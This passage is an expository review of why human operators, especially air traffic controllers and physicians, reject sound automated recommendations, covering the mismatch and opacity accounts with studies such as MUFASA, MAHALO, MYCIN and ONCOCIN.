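# Expectation failure: why operators reject automated recommendations that differ from the options they had already considered

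## What expectation failure is, and a worked case

Expectation failure occurs when a computer system recommends something that its user did not expect or cannot make sense of. It arises wherever a system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to follow them, as in air traffic control, medicine and hiring. It matters because people often reject such recommendations, including sound ones. Better algorithms do not remove the problem. A system that recommended only what its user had already decided would do little more than reassure them, so the most useful recommendations are also the ones users are most likely to reject.

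### A controller and two aircraft

In an invented case, an air traffic controller is watching two airliners at the same altitude. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, each at 480 knots, and each is 120 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross. Both will reach that point in 15 minutes. The controller must keep them at least five miles apart and has thought of two ways to do it. One is to turn A right to pass behind B, and the other is to turn B left to pass behind A. Before the controller has spoken to either pilot, the screen displays a recommendation to slow A to 450 knots.

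The recommendation is sound. At 450 knots A needs 16 minutes to reach the crossing point, B gets there a minute earlier, and the two aircraft come no closer than about 5.5 miles. Both stay on their routes. But the radar display shows very little change at first. After five minutes A is only 2.5 miles behind where it would have been, whereas a turn is visible almost at once. The controller ignores the message and turns A to the right.

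That refusal has two possible explanations. The controller may not have understood what a small speed change was supposed to achieve. This is opacity, which means that a person cannot see why the system recommends what it does. Or the controller may have seen immediately that A would slow down and B would cross first, but still preferred the turn because it was already the plan.

Either can happen without the other. If the message appears before the controller has noticed the two aircraft, there is no plan for it to contradict, but it may still make no sense to them. A message to turn A right by 60 degrees, when 10 would seem plenty, can be baffling even if the controller also planned to turn A right. Conversely, a controller who has done the arithmetic on the speed change understands it, but may still have wanted to do something else.

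The two will often occur together, since a solution that a person would not have thought of is also harder to recognise as a solution, but they call for different remedies. A line of text with the predicted distance between the aircraft supplies the information the puzzled controller lacked. The controller who preferred the turn already has that information and would need to hear why slowing A is better than turning it. According to the social science that *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) draws on, people explaining an event in ordinary conversation also often talk about a different event that did not happen but that the listener might have expected.

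### Operators, aids, trust and acceptance

The controller in this case is the operator, the person who does the task and has the final say over a system's recommendation. The system is a decision aid, which recommends a specific action or judgement and leaves the decision to the operator. In air traffic control, this recommendation is called an advisory. Zhang (2025), in a dissertation on AI decision support, calls designs of this kind "recommendation-centric", meaning that the AI delivers a closed, end-to-end answer. "Slow A to 450 knots" is such an answer, and the screen shows none of the working that led to it.

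Acceptance means acting on a recommendation, whether or not the operator likes the aid or thinks well of it, and it can be partial. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, a 2026 experiment on hiring, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of a system's ratings, and measured how far each person's rating ended up from the system's. Compromising with the system is reasonable for a rating but a poor idea for many advisories. If the controller compromised and slowed A to 465 knots, the aircraft would pass about 2.7 miles apart, which is worse than the result of following the advisory or using either turn.

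Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system under risk, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. They disagree about what kind of thing it is. In their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They noted that the most widely used definition, from research on organisations, describes a willingness to be vulnerable, and that some writers treat trust as the behaviour itself. To resolve this, they proposed that beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust, and that this attitude shapes an intention, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

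Trust and acceptance diverge because the chain can break at several points. A controller may think highly of the aid and still refuse the advisory because the turn is already worked out and checking the speed change would take half a minute needed for other aircraft. Lee and See list several such reasons: too little time to engage the automation, effort that outweighs the benefit, workload, and the operator's confidence in their own ability. Conversely, a controller with twenty aircraft on the screen and no plan may follow an aid they distrust because there is no time to find a better option. Hunsicker and colleagues found some evidence of the same gap. Participants' sense that an output had violated their expectations statistically accounted for the whole effect of inaccurate outputs on trust, but for only part of the effect on behaviour. A trust score from a questionnaire is therefore weak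 evidence about what an operator will do with the next advisory.

An explanation is information given to the operator about why the system made a recommendation or how the system works. A local explanation covers a single case, as in "A slows, B crosses first, 5.5 miles", and a global one describes how the aid searches for solutions in general. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long review written for a US military research programme, that explanations aim partly to persuade. But they say persuasion should come only as a result of understanding how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. On that view, an explanation succeeds as much when it leads an operator to reject a bad advisory as when it leads them to accept a good one.

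### Disuse and overreliance

Refusing a recommendation is not in itself a mistake. In the case so far, the right turn also keeps the aircraft apart, and A flies a few extra miles at most. But the turn might also bring A towards a third aircraft to the south that the controller has overlooked. If slowing A, as recommended, would have avoided that aircraft, the refusal is an example of disuse, which means rejecting or ignoring automation that would have helped.

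With a different change to the facts, the controller would be wrong to follow the advisory. Suppose the aid uses the speed in B's flight plan, 480 knots, but B is actually flying at 450. With no intervention, the two aircraft would pass about 5.5 miles apart. If A slows to 450 knots, they reach the crossing point at the same moment. A controller who follows this advisory commits the error of overreliance, which is following a wrong recommendation. The controller reads exactly the same message as before and is just as surprised by it.

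Disuse and misuse are concepts from research on automation in general, where they describe how people treat a machine over time. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes disuse as the neglect or underutilisation of automation and misuse as overreliance on it. Lee and See adopted both terms. As an example of misuse, they cited the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse was that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits the controllers could have brought.

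Disuse can occur without expectation failure. Parasuraman and Riley commonly trace it to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, an alarm might catch every real conflict between aircraft but also sound in one percent of harmless encounters. If one encounter in a thousand is a real conflict, about ten in every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding to that alarm has learned to expect false alarms and is not surprised by them.

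Designers want trust that tracks the quality of the aid, and Lee and See call this match calibration. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's capability changes, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of the system. If the aid tends to go wrong on speed changes, a controller with well-calibrated and specific trust might rely on it for turns but check every speed change.

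### Automation surprise and system error

Aviation has an older term, automation surprise, for a related problem. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* describes it as a case where the flight crew expects the automation to command one behaviour and it commands another. The automation acts without proposing anything first. If the aid in the invented case could send speed instructions straight to A's cockpit, the controller would have no recommendation to refuse, but would notice A falling behind and have to work out what had happened and whether to step in. Decision Research points out that such surprises add to the crew's workload even when they do not endanger the flight. A surprising recommendation demands much less of the operator, who can dismiss it and carry on, which is part of why refusal is so common.

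Expectation failure is also different from a system error, although operators can easily confuse the two. *Explanations and trust* (2023), a study of robot partners in a search-and-rescue scenario, notes that much of the research on repairing trust concerns apologies. An apology may be out of place when a robot has done something unexpected, because the unexpected act may not have been an error.

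Experiments do not always separate unexpected output from wrong output. Hunsicker and colleagues violated expectations by having the system show a suitability 40 percent below the true one for three of the six applicants. They excluded what they call positive violations, such as a system that spots a good applicant whom the decision-maker would have missed. That limit is reasonable for a study of how people detect errors, but it leaves out cases like the controller's, where the advisory was sound. Findings from such designs therefore apply more directly to unexpected output that is wrong than to unexpected output that is right.

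### Where the words come from

The phrase "expectation failure" comes from artificial intelligence research on memory. The computer scientist and psychologist Roger Schank proposed that people handle familiar situations using scripts, which are stored sequences of events such as the usual course of a restaurant meal. A script is informative mainly when it fails. If the waiter does not bring the food, the diner has to work out why, and learns something. Schank (1996) wrote in *Information Is Surprises* that what is worth knowing is "organized around the concept of expectation failure". The idea was by then more than a decade old. Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* appeared in 1982, and Collins (1985), in *Teleology + Bugs = Explanations*, used the phrase and credited a 1982 paper co-written with Schank for arguing that people must explain their failed expectations in order to learn.

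In Collins's example, a Coke machine returned every quarter put into it, accepted nickels and dimes, and then sold a 55-cent Coke for 30 cents. Collins had no model of how the machine worked inside, only a script for using one and an idea of what it was for. He inferred from these that a quarter had jammed at the top of its chute, where it blocked other quarters and added 25 cents to every customer's total.

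Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, argued that people seldom do this much reasoning from first principles. They instead adapt a stored explanation, as when an heir's sudden wealth after an untimely death suggests murder for the insurance money. Every stored explanation includes beliefs that show why the event might have been expected. Schank and Leake also warn that a stored explanation may be wrong. This matters for decision aids because nearly everyone has "the machine is faulty" as a stored explanation. It was correct for the Coke machine but would be wrong for the sound advisory to slow A. An important difference from Schank's diner is that the controller can drop the puzzle and turn the aircraft, while the diner must solve it before eating.

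Human-factors and computing papers more often use the terms expectation "violation" or "mismatch". Hunsicker and colleagues use "violation" for output that conflicts with the decision-maker's own assessment. *Supporting Serendipitous Discovery and Balanced Analysis of Online Product Reviews* (2022) uses "mismatch" for cases where shoppers were offered reviews unlike the ones they had been reading. In each of two versions of the tool, four of 25 participants did not find these suggestions useful, because they had expected reviews similar to those they had been reading. The paper suggests that commercial recommendation systems may have taught them to expect this, since such systems typically offer people things similar to what they have already chosen.

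### Four accounts of refusal

There are four competing accounts of why an operator would reject a sound recommendation. According to the mismatch account, operators reject solutions that do not resemble their own way of solving the problem (researchers call this resemblance strategic conformance). According to the opacity account, operators reject recommendations because they cannot follow the reasoning. On the inference account, operators treat the disagreement itself as evidence that the system is wrong. On the source account, operators respond to where the recommendation came from rather than its content, because they distrust machines (a tendency known as algorithm aversion) and trust themselves.

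## The mismatch account: operators prefer solutions that resemble their own

According to the mismatch account, the controller turned aircraft A instead of slowing it because that controller does not solve such problems by slowing aircraft. The controller would have resisted the advisory even if it had been clear, correct and from a trusted source. The account comes from Westin, Borst and Hilburn, human-factors researchers who study air traffic control. Their paper *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) presents the main experiment behind it, and Westin's doctoral dissertation, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the full argument.

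Strategic conformance means that a solution and the apparent reasoning behind it match those of the individual operator, not operators in general. The operator usually has to guess the aid's reasoning. One aid might recommend turning aircraft A right because it is the slower aircraft, and another because the airspace on that side is empty. A controller who would turn A right for the first reason will probably assume that both aids reasoned the same way, and so give them credit for reasoning the controller has never seen.

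### Optimal solutions and workable ones

Programs that resolve conflicts (pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless someone acts) typically search for the solution that minimises some quantity, which their designers have to choose. For aircraft A and B, suppose that the right turn would add three miles to A's flight, and that slowing down would delay A by a minute. A program that minimises distance would slow A, because that adds no miles, whereas one that minimises delay would turn A, because flying three more miles at its original speed takes only about 23 seconds. Neither calculation includes the controller's attention, which the slow-acting speed change would occupy for longer than the turn.

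Controllers consider how much of their own attention a solution will need. The research that Westin reviews describes them as satisficing, which means settling for the first solution that is good enough. They seem to keep a mental library of solutions and take the first one that works, especially when they are busy. Fothergill and colleagues identified 13 such strategies. For crossing aircraft, the most common was to turn one behind the other, which controllers describe as "set and forget" because it takes one instruction and little monitoring. Turning one aircraft ahead of the other is harder to judge and needs more monitoring. Some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly, which shares the detour between them.

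Controllers therefore have practical reasons to prefer familiar solutions. They have to supervise whatever solution they accept alongside all the other traffic, and they already know how a familiar one unfolds and where it tends to go wrong. A familiar solution is also quicker to check. Kirwan and Flynn, whom Westin quotes, argued that a controller can evaluate an advisory rapidly if it is similar to what they might have thought of and they can quickly infer the reason for it. With a dozen aircraft on the screen, a controller may not consider an advisory at all if it takes a few seconds longer to check.

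However, the same research gives a reason to expect less resistance. Someone who settles for the first workable solution should be willing to accept an automated one if it arrives before they have found their own. The mismatch account therefore applies most clearly to operators who already have a plan or would form one within seconds. Westin expects it to fit experts better than novices, who have not yet settled into a way of working. Westin also expects a solution that matches the operator's own to be most valuable where there is no agreed standard for the best answer, as in most conflicts between aircraft.

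### How controllers received earlier tools

The developers of early conflict-resolution programs such as AERA and ARC 2000 aimed for full automation. When that proved unfeasible, they turned parts of these programs into decision aids for controllers, who sometimes rejected the aids or used them in ways the designers had not intended. In one set of simulations, controllers felt that the automation was occasionally "fighting" them over how to solve a conflict.

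One example is the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which warned controllers of coming conflicts. Bolic studied its adoption and concluded that controllers rejected it in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they handled them. Its advice often came after they had spotted the problem, so they found it too slow. They used it instead to amend routes and to replace their paper flight-tracking strips. Westin counts this as a case of mismatch, but that is only partly convincing, because late advice is a nuisance even when it agrees with the operator's own plan. Westin also acknowledges that other researchers have blamed the rejection of such tools on inaccurate predictions and false alarms, neither of which has much to do with problem-solving style.

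The Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) provides a better test because its developers tried to remove the mismatch. They collected controllers' own strategies into a library and looked for about four solutions to each conflict that would suit most controllers, with 80 percent as a reasonable target. The tool then displayed a ranked list of solutions. In small trials, experienced controllers received it favourably overall, but they often stopped to check how good the solutions were and sometimes doubted that one would work. They also spent a lot of time searching the list for one they liked. Preferences also differed between control centres. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change their altitude.

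Westin attributes the searching to CORA matching the average controller and so failing to match any particular one. But doubts about whether a solution would work are doubts about the tool's competence, and a closer match might not have removed them. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed advisories that were certain to work and differed only in how well they matched the person receiving them.

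### Replaying controllers' own solutions

In the European research project MUFASA, researchers asked whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand and later presented the recordings as the output of a decision aid.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic, meaning aircraft cruising between airports, three were trainees close to finishing, and one worked in a tower. In the first week, after some practice, each controller worked through 16 traffic scenarios. Each scenario lasted two minutes, with traffic moving at four times normal speed, and contained one conflict that the researchers had planted among other aircraft. Only four of the scenarios were different. Each appeared four times,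 rotated and with new names for the entry and exit points, so that the controllers would not recognise it. All the aircraft flew at one altitude, so controllers could resolve conflicts only by changing heading or speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked in colour the headings that would lead to a conflict.

Over the next two weeks the researchers coded each solution by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether the change was to heading, speed or both, and in which direction. They then prepared advisories for each controller. Half replayed the controller's own solution to the same scenario, and half showed a colleague's different but safe solution. A controller who had turned aircraft B to the right might see that turn again or see a colleague's decision to slow aircraft A.

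In the final week the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Each advisory appeared with a beep and a drawing of the new heading or speed, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The instructions said that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged controllers to find solutions they preferred. In the debriefing, controllers reported recognising no replays.

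Controllers accepted 75.0 percent of the advisories based on their own solutions and 56.6 percent of those based on a colleague's. They also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. They were faster even when rejecting their own solutions, taking 6.0 seconds compared with 7.2 for a colleague's. This puzzled Westin, who had expected controllers to reject an advisory more quickly the more it differed from their own preference. The controllers may have seriously considered the unfamiliar advisories before rejecting them.

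### What the replays establish

The design rules out some rival explanations. Every advisory came from a human controller, appeared on the same display and was labelled as automated. If controllers had simply distrusted machines, they would have rejected advisories that resembled their own solutions as often as those that differed.

The evidence does less to rule out opacity, because unfamiliar solutions are also harder to follow. The controllers may have rejected their colleagues' solutions because they did not want them or because they could not quickly see the reasons for them. Westin recommends that future studies directly measure whether operators better understand advisories that match their own solutions.

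Part of the gap in acceptance could also reflect a preference for better solutions over worse ones. The planted conflicts had uneven geometries, so some solutions required smaller detours than others. Some solutions were also much more popular than others, and a controller who had chosen the popular one could only receive a less popular one as the mismatch. A solution may be unpopular because it is worse, so the mismatched advisories may have been worse overall. The same solution could be a match for one controller and a mismatch for another, which should have partly balanced the quality of the two groups.

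Even at face value, the effect is moderate. Controllers accepted more than half of the mismatched advisories, and they refused a quarter of their own replayed solutions. If they would refuse a quarter of advisories regardless of match, then about 25 of the 43 refusals per 100 mismatched advisories would have happened anyway, and the mismatch caused only about 18. This estimate assumes that the replays matched what the controllers wanted at the time, which is doubtful.

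### Busy traffic

The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advisory matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0 percent in the quieter ones. Westin first suggests that controllers evaluated advisories less thoroughly under time pressure, but later in the dissertation argues that they evaluated them adequately and used quiet periods to try alternatives. Both explanations fit satisficing, since a busy person has more reason to accept a solution that is good enough.

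But the scenarios differed in their planted conflicts as well as in the number of aircraft. In the two busy scenarios, more than 90 percent of the solutions that controllers had produced by hand sent the same aircraft across first, compared with 64 and 77 percent in the quiet ones. A colleague's solution to a busy scenario might therefore involve a different aircraft or a different turn but still lead to the same order at the crossing. If controllers care mainly about that order, many of the "mismatched" advisories in busy traffic were similar to the controllers' own solutions.

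The evidence for this alternative is mixed. The gap in agreement ratings between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues' was about half as large in the busy scenarios as in the quiet ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in acceptance was slightly larger in busy traffic. An experiment would have to place the same conflict in both light and heavy traffic to separate the effect of workload from that of conflict type.

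### Why controllers refused their own solutions

The controllers may have refused the replayed solutions because they disliked advice from a machine, or advice from anyone. Westin took the idea of disguised replays from Fuld and colleagues, whose participants watched their own recorded performance and blamed more of the faults on automation than on themselves. Their result suggests that a label can change how people judge identical behaviour, although Westin's small experiment on the source of advice found no such effect on acceptance.

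Another possibility is that the controllers had changed their minds. Each replay came from a single run of the scenario two or three weeks earlier. If a controller solves the same conflict differently on different days, a replay of an earlier solution may not match the one the controller would choose now. To find out how often this happens, Westin compared each controller's four manual solutions to the same conflict.

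Whether two solutions are the same depends on how one describes them, so Westin used three descriptions:

- how many aircraft the controller moved, then which one, by what means and in which direction
- whether the aircraft that the controller moved first passed ahead of the other or behind it
- which of the two aircraft ended up in front, whichever one the controller had moved

Suppose a controller turns A left to pass behind B on one occasion. On another, the same controller turns B right and then A right, so that B passes behind A. These solutions differ under the first description, because one involves a single aircraft and the other involves both. They are the same under the second, because the first aircraft to turn goes behind in each case. They differ under the third, because B is in front the first time and A is in front the second.

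Westin counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four attempts agreed. Controllers often met this standard for broad choices but rarely for details. In one of the quiet scenarios, 10 of the 16 were consistent in whether they moved one aircraft or both, but only one was consistent down to the direction of the turn or speed change. The group produced 32 different solutions in 63 attempts at that scenario.

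*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where nine trainees and five experienced controllers each solved a symmetrical right-angle conflict four times. The two aircraft had the same speed and were the same distance from the crossing, so neither was the obvious one to move. Eight of the 14 participants acted first on one aircraft twice and on the other twice. One participant sent the same aircraft behind every time, but did so by moving that aircraft twice and the other aircraft twice. Replaying any one of those solutions would have matched this participant's aim every time, but half the time it would have named a different aircraft from the one the participant moved.

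This makes inconsistency a plausible explanation for at least some of the refusals. It is also a problem for the mismatch account, because personal advisories are worth building only if operators are consistent with themselves and different from each other. The Shannon controllers mostly agreed with each other where they were most consistent. In one of the busy scenarios, all 16 consistently chose the same aircraft to pass in front, so any colleague's usual solution would have given the same result. The controllers differed more from each other in the details, but each controller was also less consistent about those details.

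The standard for consistency was also low. A controller who tossed a coin to choose between two options, such as passing ahead or behind, would make the same choice in at least three of four attempts 62.5 percent of the time. For this choice, 50, 62.5, 75 and 81 percent of Shannon controllers counted as consistent in the four scenarios, so the results in two scenarios were no better than chance. Westin recognises that four repetitions are few and suggests that about 20 would have been better.

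Some controllers seem to have personal styles. When they moved an aircraft in the other quiet scenario, 7 of the 16 controllers consistently sent it ahead and 5 consistently sent it behind, so no single standard solution could have matched them all. In the Swedish group, all five experienced controllers were consistent in this choice, and four of them favoured passing behind. Six of the nine trainees were consistent, and three favoured each option. Experience may therefore make controllers individually more consistent and more like one another, but five experienced controllers are too few to settle the matter.

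If people's inconsistent solutions across replays had hidden a stronger preference, closer matching should have revealed it. In two later experiments with the Swedish participants, the researchers based matched advisories on solutions that a person had used at least three times out of four. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports that matching had small effects. The experienced controllers accepted matched and mismatched advisories equally often, and the trainees accepted matched ones slightly more often. With five people in one experiment and nine in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the results don't support the idea that closer matching has a larger effect.

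### Personal, average and optimised advisories

A later European project, MAHALO, compared matching with alternatives. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, repeated six times). Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that recommended solutions to two of those conflicts.

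The advisories came from three models. A personal model reflected the individual controller's earlier solutions, and a group model reflected those of all the controllers. The third model did not use their solutions and searched for the smallest detour that kept the aircraft apart. The researchers also varied how much the display showed about each advisory. Controllers could accept an advisory or modify it, for example by changing the heading by a few degrees. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it and work with the other aircraft instead, so the Italian trial mainly measured how much controllers altered the advisories.

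If matching drives acceptance, the personal advisories should have done best in all four combinations of country and conflict. They did not, as the agreement ratings show:

| Trial | Conflict angle | Agreement with the advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68 degrees | Optimised higher than personal and group |
| Italy | 134 degrees | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden | 68 degrees | Personal and optimised higher than group |
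| Sweden | 134 degrees | Personal and group higher than optimised |

The first Italian result is the hardest to reconcile with the mismatch account. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advisories than with the personal ones, and also tended to rate them as closer to what they would have done themselves. The difference in similarity ratings was statistically significant on the simplest display. Either the personal models did not capture the controllers' preferences, or people tend to regard a solution they like as one they would have chosen.

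The personal models were weak. Each was based on only six solutions per conflict, too few to train a machine-learning model, so the researchers built the models from regularities they found in each controller's solutions. Most controllers, however, had varied in which aircraft they chose, which way they turned it and how much space they left. The trial is therefore inconclusive as a test of perfectly matched advice. It is more informative about what a personalised aid would be like in practice, since real systems would also have to learn from people who do not always solve a problem the same way.

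The optimised model also behaved differently in the two countries because the researchers had given it different options. In Italy it issued advisories about 20 seconds into the scenario, with a target separation of roughly 7 miles between aircraft. In Sweden it issued them more than a minute later, with a target of about 10.5 miles. Controllers in Italy may have liked the optimised advisories because they were efficient, and some in Sweden may have disliked them because they came late and left more space than necessary.

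Separation distance was one of the more useful clues to how controllers would respond. The researchers divided controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the one the optimised advisory aimed for, and those with similar preferences generally responded more favourably. In Italy, for the 134-degree conflict on the most detailed display, the typical controller in the closer group left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by about 2.6 miles.

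This finding calls for some caution because the researchers formed the groups after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three displays gave 84 possible comparisons. Eleven reached the usual threshold for significance, while chance alone would produce about four. One of the eleven went in the opposite direction. The pattern is probably real, but individual results could easily be due to chance.

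If the mismatch account is right, it may need to be narrower. Controllers might be flexible about which aircraft turns, and in which direction, but care about how much space the solution leaves between aircraft. That would fit their inconsistency over details, and it would explain how an algorithm that uses no information about a controller can still produce advisories the controller likes.

The project's own conclusions were more favourable to personalisation. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) gave the design guideline that controllers are more likely to accept and agree with a system that adapts to their individual preferences. The Swedish results broadly support this, but the Italian ones do not. Another guideline is that advisories based on the group's preferences bring no added benefit, but in the second Swedish conflict, controllers agreed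 with the group advisories significantly more than with the optimised ones. Both guidelines are more general than the results, which varied by conflict and country.

### Evidence from outside air traffic control

Research on driving provides some support for the idea that people prefer automation that behaves as they do. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Goodrich and Boer, whose work Westin reviews, based their design on how skilled drivers brake, regulate their speed and keep their distance. When they tuned the system to drivers' own behaviour and thresholds, drivers trusted it more and were better at noticing its limits and taking back control. Noticing the system's limits is different from accepting it. A familiar style may make errors easier to spot because drivers who know when they would normally brake can tell when the system is braking too late. But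 cruise control acts continuously without waiting for the driver's approval, so these results show more about how people supervise automation than about how they respond to a recommendation.

Research on the spread of new technology is consistent with this account. Everett Rogers, who studied why people adopt some innovations and ignore others, found that one of the main influences was compatibility, meaning how well an innovation fits people's values, needs and past experience. Later work on information systems suggests that compatibility affects adoption indirectly, by making a technology seem more useful and easier to use. If the same is true for the controller, a familiar advisory would be attractive because it is easy to check and carry out. An unfamiliar advisory that was equally easy to check might then be accepted just as readily.

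These studies concern the decision to adopt a technology, which differs from accepting a single recommendation. Westin notes that researchers have not established a link between accepting a system's output and accepting the system.

Westin nevertheless suggests that matching may matter most when a system is new. Operators have to use an aid to learn that it is reliable, and they may not use it if its first recommendations look wrong to them. Once they have seen it perform well, they might care more about its record than its style. An aid could therefore start by imitating the operator and gradually introduce better solutions. These experiments cannot test that idea because the controllers used the advisories only briefly, and it would take months of use to show whether the preference for familiar solutions fades.

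## The opacity account: operators refuse what they cannot follow

The Shannon controllers took about a second longer to respond to a colleague's solution than to one of their own. According to the opacity account, they spent that second trying to work out what the unfamiliar solution was for, and refused it when they could not.

On this account, operators are responsible for the outcome and cannot check a recommendation without knowing what it is meant to achieve. It is therefore sensible for them to refuse it and carry on with a plan they can check, even if the recommendation is sound. They already have reasons for a recommendation that matches their plan, but when one differs, the screen usually does not show its purpose. The controller in the invented case would, on this view, slow aircraft A as readily as turn it if the purpose were clear.

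If that is right, the remedy looks simpler than the personalised aids described in the previous section. Designers would only need to explain the recommendation, not imitate each operator.

### What physicians asked for

This idea has a long history in medicine. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give. It applied if-then rules, and physicians could type commands such as WHY and HOW to see its reasoning. Its builders believed that physicians had rejected earlier programs, which relied on statistics, largely because those programs could not explain their advice. They admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that this was an intuition, which only controlled studies in a working clinic could have proved.

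*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a 1980 survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were those who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and local physicians. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers. The questionnaire covered which uses of computers the physicians would accept, what effects they expected, and what they would demand of a system that gave advice.

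Physicians rated 15 possible demands of a system on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, and being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. The demands that the system never make a wrong diagnosis and never make an error in planning treatment both had negative averages. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that offered advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

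The survey is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems. No item asked whether the advice should usually be right, so the ranking shows that physicians did not insist on perfection, but not that they valued explanation above ordinary accuracy. Few of them could have used the kind of system they were describing, and asking for explanations on a questionnaire does not show that they would refuse unexplained advice when treating a patient.

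The demand that a system should simulate physicians' thought processes, which bears on the mismatch account, came seventh, with an average of 0.64. Physicians therefore wanted a program to reason as they did, but they cared considerably more that it explain itself. When Teach and Shortliffe looked for groups of demands that physicians tended to rate alike, they found explanation in a group with portability, common sense and the ability to learn, but simulating physicians' thinking was not in that group. These physicians seem to have treated being able to follow a program as separate from having it think like them.

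### Why good advice went unused

MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but no hospital ever used it routinely. Its builders gave reasons they called "mundane". Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult the program, a physician had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of which meant retyping laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The physician could not enter an important fact until the program asked about it. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour when the computer was busy.

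MYCIN is a poor example of operators refusing what they cannot follow. Its builders expected physicians to reject it and never put it on the wards, so there were no refusals to study. The case does show that an explanation cannot help someone who never asks for the advice.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, was tested more fairly. It helped physicians treat cancer patients enrolled in experiments that compared different courses of chemotherapy. Each experiment's written plan was often 40 to 60 pages long, and a large centre might have 30 to 60 such plans in use. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981) listed the project's first goal as showing that a program able to explain itself could gain acceptance in a busy clinic. Physicians at Stanford's oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN in May 1981. When a physician moved the cursor to a recommended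 dose, a brief justification appeared at the top of the screen. The physician could then approve or change the dose.

Physicians did use ONCOCIN, but its builders had changed much more than the explanations. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form physicians would otherwise have filled in by hand. The program also printed the notes for each visit, which saved physicians from dictating them, and the builders report that this immediately made it more attractive. Nobody can tell from this history how much the justifications contributed to its use.

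Some of the later changes reduced disagreement without explaining anything. At first, physicians had to justify even small departures from the program's doses. They objected because they might have chosen a slightly different dose only to get a more convenient pill size. The builders then set a range for each drug within which differences did not matter. They also made the program repeat the dose the physician had prescribed at the previous visit if it was within the acceptable range. This was a simple form of strategic conformance, even though the builders considered explanation the most important requirement.

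### The question that surprise raises

The opacity account rests on a theory about when people want explanations. Schank's diner looks for an explanation when the food does not arrive, but would not think to ask why it did. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to computer systems. They argue that explanations are often unnecessary and become useful when something triggers the need for them, such as surprise or a violated expectation.

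They cite research by Lamia Alam, one of the group, on a simulated medical diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

Surprise also affects what people want to know. They usually ask a contrastive question, "why this and not that?", in which "that" (the foil) is typically what they expected. A good answer identifies what made the difference between the two. Mueller and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which changing one thing changes the result, so the thing changed must be the cause.

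One of ONCOCIN's rules makes a useful illustration. It applies to certain drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease, and it sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous one if two conditions hold:

- the patient is starting the first cycle of treatment since a cycle was aborted
- the patient's blood counts do not call for a reduced dose

Suppose a physician sees the normal blood counts, expects to give the full dose, and is surprised when the program recommends 75 percent. Printing the whole rule would fully explain how the program reached its answer. But the condition about normal blood counts only repeats what the physician already knows and, if anything, makes the reduction look stranger. The program recommended less than the full dose because of the aborted cycle. A colleague who expected the program to halve the dose would ask why it wasn't reduced further, and for that person the normal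 blood counts might be the important part.

The same holds for the controller, who asks, "Why not turn A right?" Turning A adds three miles, while slowing it adds no distance. A controller who had planned to turn B would need a different comparison.

This makes explanation a harder remedy than it first appeared. Answering a contrastive question requires the foil, which here is the operator's own plan. People seldom state their plans, so the aid would have to infer the plan or prompt the operator for it. A personalised aid needs the same information to imitate the operator, but an aid that explains can still recommend something better than the operator's plan.

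### Testing the contrastive theory

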